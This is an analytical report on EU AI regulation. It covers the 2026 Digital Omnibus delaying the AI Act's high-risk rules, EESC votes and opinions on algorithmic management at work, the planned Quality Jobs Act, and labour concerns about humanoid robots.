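On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to reduce the burden of the AI Act by simplifying parts of it and delaying others. Four years earlier, in its reply to the 2021 opinion, the Commission had called the Act's extra costs "very small", at about €6,000 to €7,000 per system for developers.

A major reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards. These technical documents explain how to meet the Act's requirements, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Without standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves what counted as, for example, an adequate level of accuracy.

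The committee adopted its opinion on 18 March 2026, with Heiko Willems, a German member of the Employers' Group, as rapporteur. The EESC's *Record of the Proceedings* (2026) shows a unanimous vote, with no amendments and no general debate. According to the EESC's *Digital Omnibus*, the committee supported the delay and wanted the deadlines to depend on whether standards were available and whether inspection bodies had enough capacity. It also asked for safeguards where a provider decides that its own system is not high-risk, so that national authorities would know about it. The committee welcomed simplification but warned against weakening the protections in the AI Act and data protection law.

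Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May, less than two months after the opinion. Parliament approved it in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Council gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

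It sets fixed dates for the high-risk rules to apply: 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The committee got the delay it wanted, but not the link it wanted between those dates and the availability of standards. By October 2026 only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI had appeared. If the others are still missing in December 2027, the rules for listed uses will apply anyway.

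In its reply to the opinion, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European Commission defended a clear time limit because it wanted legal certainty for companies and did not want central rules to stay out of use indefinitely. The Commission has the better argument, because companies do much of the work of writing standards. Without a time limit, slow work on the standards could have postponed the companies' own obligations.

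The delay also worsens a problem the committee raised in 2021. The committee wanted the Act to cover systems already in use, because companies could otherwise rush products out before the rules began. The Commission considered covering them disproportionate and often technically impossible. Under Article 111, most high-risk systems already on the market come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, with a separate deadline for systems meant for public authorities. A later start therefore lets more systems avoid the requirements.

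In 2021 the committee had wanted stricter rules than the Commission, but the Commission took the stricter position on AI that companies use internally. In its reply, it discussed a simplified approach for such AI but wrote that recruitment systems should count as high-risk even when a company uses them only within its own group, because they can affect people's rights and opportunities in the same way.

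The omnibus also tightened the Act by adding prohibitions that have applied since 2 December 2026, including one on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. An unofficial guide to the Act, *Chapter II*, now lists ten banned practices, up from eight in 2024.

Critics who consider the Act too demanding think the omnibus changed too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. The committee had less reason to complain, because it had asked for more time and for the main safeguards to stay in place.

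## AI at work and the split between unions and employers

The EESC split over AI at work on 18 March 2026, adopting an opinion on it by 157 votes to 77. Its vote on the Digital Omnibus the same day was unanimous. Only three members had voted against the 2017 opinion, which included ten paragraphs on work and skills.

### What the committee expected in 2017

The committee expected AI to take over parts of jobs more often than whole jobs, because most jobs combine several kinds of task. Nearly everyone, though, would see some of their tasks automated. The EESC cited Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT for the view that older machines mostly replaced muscle while new ones replace mental work, which exposes highly skilled staff too. Workers could use the time they saved for other tasks, but only if governments and the social partners worked to make this happen.

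The committee preferred AI that works with people to AI that replaces them, and wanted workers to help develop such systems. Nurses, for example, would help design a hospital's shift-planning software so that it was useful to them and left them enough control over their work. The committee also warned that AI gave employers new ways to track staff, that algorithms were already assigning work without human involvement, and that workers could lose important skills.

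The committee wrote that opinions differed on how quickly and how much work would change, and that nobody could predict how many new jobs would appear. It cited no forecast of job losses, although Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

In August 2025 Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which measured part of the effect using American payroll records. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The losses were concentrated where AI mostly automates tasks instead of helping people with them, which supports the committee's preference. But the result also suggests a gap in the committee's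 reasoning, because a company whose experienced staff work faster may hire fewer beginners even if AI takes over few whole jobs. The study covers one country and can't fully rule out other causes, such as a slump in technology hiring.

### The fair transition opinion

In 2018 the committee returned to the subject with an own-initiative opinion on a fair transition, which supported a European transition fund to help manage the digital transformation "in a socially responsible way". The committee also wanted employers to apply the existing rules on informing and consulting workers when they introduced AI or robots, and the EU to strengthen those rules. The Commission's planned ethics guidelines were to set limits on how intelligent machines interact with workers, and to require transparency when companies use AI to recruit, assess or supervise people.

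The EU took a similar step in 2021 by widening its existing fund for displaced workers to cover redundancies caused by digitalisation or automation. The fund helps people who have lost their jobs, but it does little for those who keep their jobs and are now supervised by software. Supervision by software became the main source of disagreement between unions and employers.

The committee was still broadly in agreement in October 2024, when it adopted an opinion on AI in public services by 190 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. The Polish edition, the EESC's *Rozwijanie możliwości i zarządzanie ryzykiem w związku z nowymi technologiami* (2025), includes a duty on public employers to tell staff about AI monitoring. The committee did not request a new law on AI at work in that opinion's conclusions, but it did in its next opinion.

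### "Pro-worker AI" and the counter-opinion

Franca Salis-Madinier, a French trade unionist, drafted the own-initiative opinion "Pro-worker AI", which the committee adopted on 22 January 2025. The majority wanted a dedicated EU law to make employers discuss AI systems with workers' representatives. According to the EESC's *Pro-worker AI*, this law should also:

- extend to all workers the protections against algorithmic management (the use of software to assign, monitor, assess or discipline workers) that the EU's Platform Work Directive gives people who work through apps
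- strengthen the rules on informing and consulting staff when a company introduces high-risk AI
- give workers' representatives the assessments that employers already have to write when their use of personal data is risky
- make providers assess the effects on fundamental rights before anyone uses a high-risk system
- help enforce Article 88 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets countries set specific rules for employees' data

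The majority also asked for explicit guidance on how health and safety law applies to AI, and for guidelines on testing AI in real workplaces.

Companies can meet the demand to share assessments they have already written at little cost. A new assessment by the provider costs much more and may be less useful, because the seller of a performance-scoring tool cannot know whether a customer will use it to plan training or to choose whom to dismiss.

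The Employers' Group responded with a counter-opinion. Its president, Stefano Mallia, said that the EU already had a wide legal framework, which it should fully enforce while ensuring that companies follow the human-in-command principle. "There is no need for additional legislation," he said in a statement reproduced in the Bulgarian Industrial Association's *EESC Employers' Group lodges counter-opinion*. The group argued that new rules would contradict the EU's promise to cut reporting requirements by 25%, and that changing the framework before companies had applied it would discourage investment in AI.

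The employers proposed better guidance on existing law, more training, and help for companies that adopt AI, especially small ones. They also supported strong social dialogue, meaning talks between employers and unions, as long as it respected national practices. That condition matters because in some countries unions and employers settle such questions by collective agreement, and an EU law could interfere with those agreements.

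The counter-opinion lost by 112 votes to 136, with 11 abstentions. The EESC Employers' Group (2025) said the counter-opinion received a third of the votes, but its share was about 43%. If the three groups had turned out equally, the employers would have had fewer than 90 votes, so some members of other groups probably voted with them. The opinion itself then passed by 142 votes to 103, with 14 abstentions, according to the EESC.

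Unions and employers agreed on most of the risks. The employers' own statement lists more intense work, stress, closer monitoring, a lack of human oversight, loss of autonomy, and skills that quickly become obsolete. The two sides disagreed about whether existing law deals with these risks and whether more laws would hold Europe back.

On the second point, the employers cited a ranking of national strength in AI in which France and Germany were the only EU countries in the top ten. The ranking shows that Europe is behind, but it doesn't show that labour law is the reason. Germany made the top ten even though its works councils, which represent employees within a company, have a say over technology that monitors staff. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers preserved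 the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. Three firms are too few to settle the question, but the result is some evidence against the idea that consultation must slow companies down.

Labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano also cite an EU survey from October 2026 in which 42% of small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger "mid-caps" used AI or algorithmic management. 36% named performance monitoring as a current use. A study by Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, associates such monitoring with job strain and exhaustion. This doesn't show that the software causes the strain, since companies may monitor jobs that were already stressful. Still, the figures suggest that algorithmic management is not a problem only for delivery riders.

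### Software that ranks staff for dismissal

Suppose a retailer with 400 employees at one site plans to cut 40 jobs. It buys software that scores employees on sales, absences and customer ratings, and ranks them for dismissal.

The AI Act classes AI used in dismissal decisions as high-risk. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, the retailer will have to tell workers and their representatives before it uses such a system, and have a competent person oversee it. A dismissed employee will be able to ask what part the system played in the decision. But the retailer won't need the union's consent, and as an ordinary private company it won't have to assess the effects on fundamental rights. If the software only applies a fixed formula that managers wrote, it probably doesn't count as AI, in which case none of these rules apply. Software that was on the market before December 2027 may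 also be exempt.

The GDPR covers personal data, so it applies whether or not the software is AI. The retailer must tell staff how it uses their data. The GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions also cover dismissals, but the retailer could try to avoid those limits by having a manager sign each dismissal. That may not be enough if the manager simply follows the ranking. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

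Older labour law also helps, which supports the employers' side. Because the retailer is dismissing so many people at once, the EU directive on collective redundancies requires it to consult workers' representatives and normally to tell them the criteria for choosing who is dismissed. Discrimination law also applies, for instance if the absence score counts against people with disabilities.

Under the Platform Work Directive, a human must take any decision to end a food delivery courier's contract or close their account. The courier can demand written reasons and a review. The platform must consult workers' representatives about its automated systems, and it may not process data about couriers' emotional state or private conversations. These rules apply whether or not the systems count as AI. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write them into national law, according to The Brussels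 Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

The employers are therefore right that existing law already covers much of the problem, but it still gives a platform courier a firmer guarantee of a human decision than it gives a shop assistant. Lawmakers started with platforms because platforms often manage people almost entirely through software, but that reason gets weaker as ordinary companies adopt the same tools. Better enforcement would also leave a gap. As Aloisi and De Stefano point out, an employer can comply fully with data protection rules and still set unreasonable targets.

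### The March 2026 opinion

The Cypriot presidency of the Council asked the committee for an exploratory opinion on job quality, including the use of AI. Nicoletta Merlo, an Italian member of the Workers' Group, drafted the opinion, which was more cautious than "Pro-worker AI". According to the EESC's *Summary of Adopted Opinions* (2026), the committee recognised that AI could improve safety, work organisation and work-life balance. It also said that employers should cover stress and more intense work, where relevant, in the health and safety assessments they already have to make.

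The committee supported a European Parliament resolution of December 2025. Parliament wanted the Commission to examine existing law, then propose rules on algorithmic management that did not overlap with it. Parliament also wanted humans to make the final decisions on ending or renewing contracts and changing pay, as Poland Insight's *MEPs Call for EU Rules on Algorithmic Management* (2026) reports. The committee added that the principles of the Platform Work Directive could extend to all workers.

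Eleven members, including the former president Christa Schweng of the Employers' Group, tabled nine amendments. The plenary accepted one, which added "if necessary" to a description of the Commission's plans, and rejected the other eight. The EESC's *Quality in employment and working conditions* (2026), which records the debate, shows that the amendments would have weakened the call for a new law in several places. Two would have removed the support for extending the platform rules and stressed "human in command" instead. They lost by 96 votes to 131 and 99 to 128.

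Both sides now invoke human-in-command, the committee's best-known principle. The employers treat it as something companies can follow under existing law, while the majority wants rights that workers can enforce. The 2017 opinion is vague about who should decide, which helps the employers, because a manager who installs the ranking software without asking anyone has still kept a human in charge. But the passage on work supports the unions, since it connects human-in-command with involving workers in the design of the systems they use.

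Employers wanted the opinion to say that companies should inform and consult workers "in line with applicable EU and national law and national practices". They lost by 107 to 121, with 5 abstentions, in the closest vote on the opinion. The committee had included a similar reference to national rules in its 2024 opinion on public services, with hardly any opposition. By 2026, with a new EU law in prospect, the majority may have read the phrase as an argument against going beyond existing rules.

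The final vote was 157 to 77, with 10 abstentions. Some members who had backed the amendments must therefore have accepted the opinion anyway or missed the final vote. Schweng thanked Merlo for her positive approach and said the amendments covered points they had not agreed on.

### The Quality Jobs Act

National employment ministers also disagreed on 9 March 2026 about whether the EU needed new rules on AI at work, according to Agence Europe's *Quality jobs*. The next day, the Commission replied to Parliament without committing to a law. A parliamentary source called the reply "real doublespeak" in Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026).

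The European Commission became more specific in July, when it opened a second consultation of unions and employers on a planned Quality Jobs Act. The Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists more transparent automated decisions and protection from excessive monitoring among the aims. In its reply to the first consultation, the European Trade Union Confederation had already called for binding legislation on algorithmic management (ETUC, 2026).

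At the end of November the Commission had still not adopted the proposal. Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, hoped it would adopt the text, with a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence at work* reported that she had told the committee in January 2025, the day after the "Pro-worker AI" vote, that she was determined to push for new legislation.

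If the chapter only requires employers to inform staff, it will add little to the retailer's duties under the AI Act, except where the software doesn't count as AI. Aloisi and De Stefano want more, including independent human review, a duty to suspend harmful systems, and collective bargaining over whether and how a company introduces a system. Bargaining would give workers some of the say over use that human-in-command promises. It would also let unions delay systems that might benefit customers or other workers, so employers have reason to resist it even if they accept the other protections.

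### Humanoid robots

The committee has also been working on an opinion about humanoid robots in industry and daily life. The EESC's page on it, *How to integrate thousands of humanoid robots in the near future* (2026), still described plans in mid-June 2026 and gave no adopted text or vote. The opinion aims to help European companies compete in a field that could matter more as the population ages, and to examine the legal and ethical questions and the challenges for workers.

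industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, has already raised one of those challenges. It objects that, since recent changes to EU law, the AI Act no longer automatically treats AI in machinery as high-risk. A robot working beside people in a warehouse will still have to meet the safety requirements of the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 2027. But besides accidents, the unions fear that such robots will collect data on the people around them and set the pace of their work.
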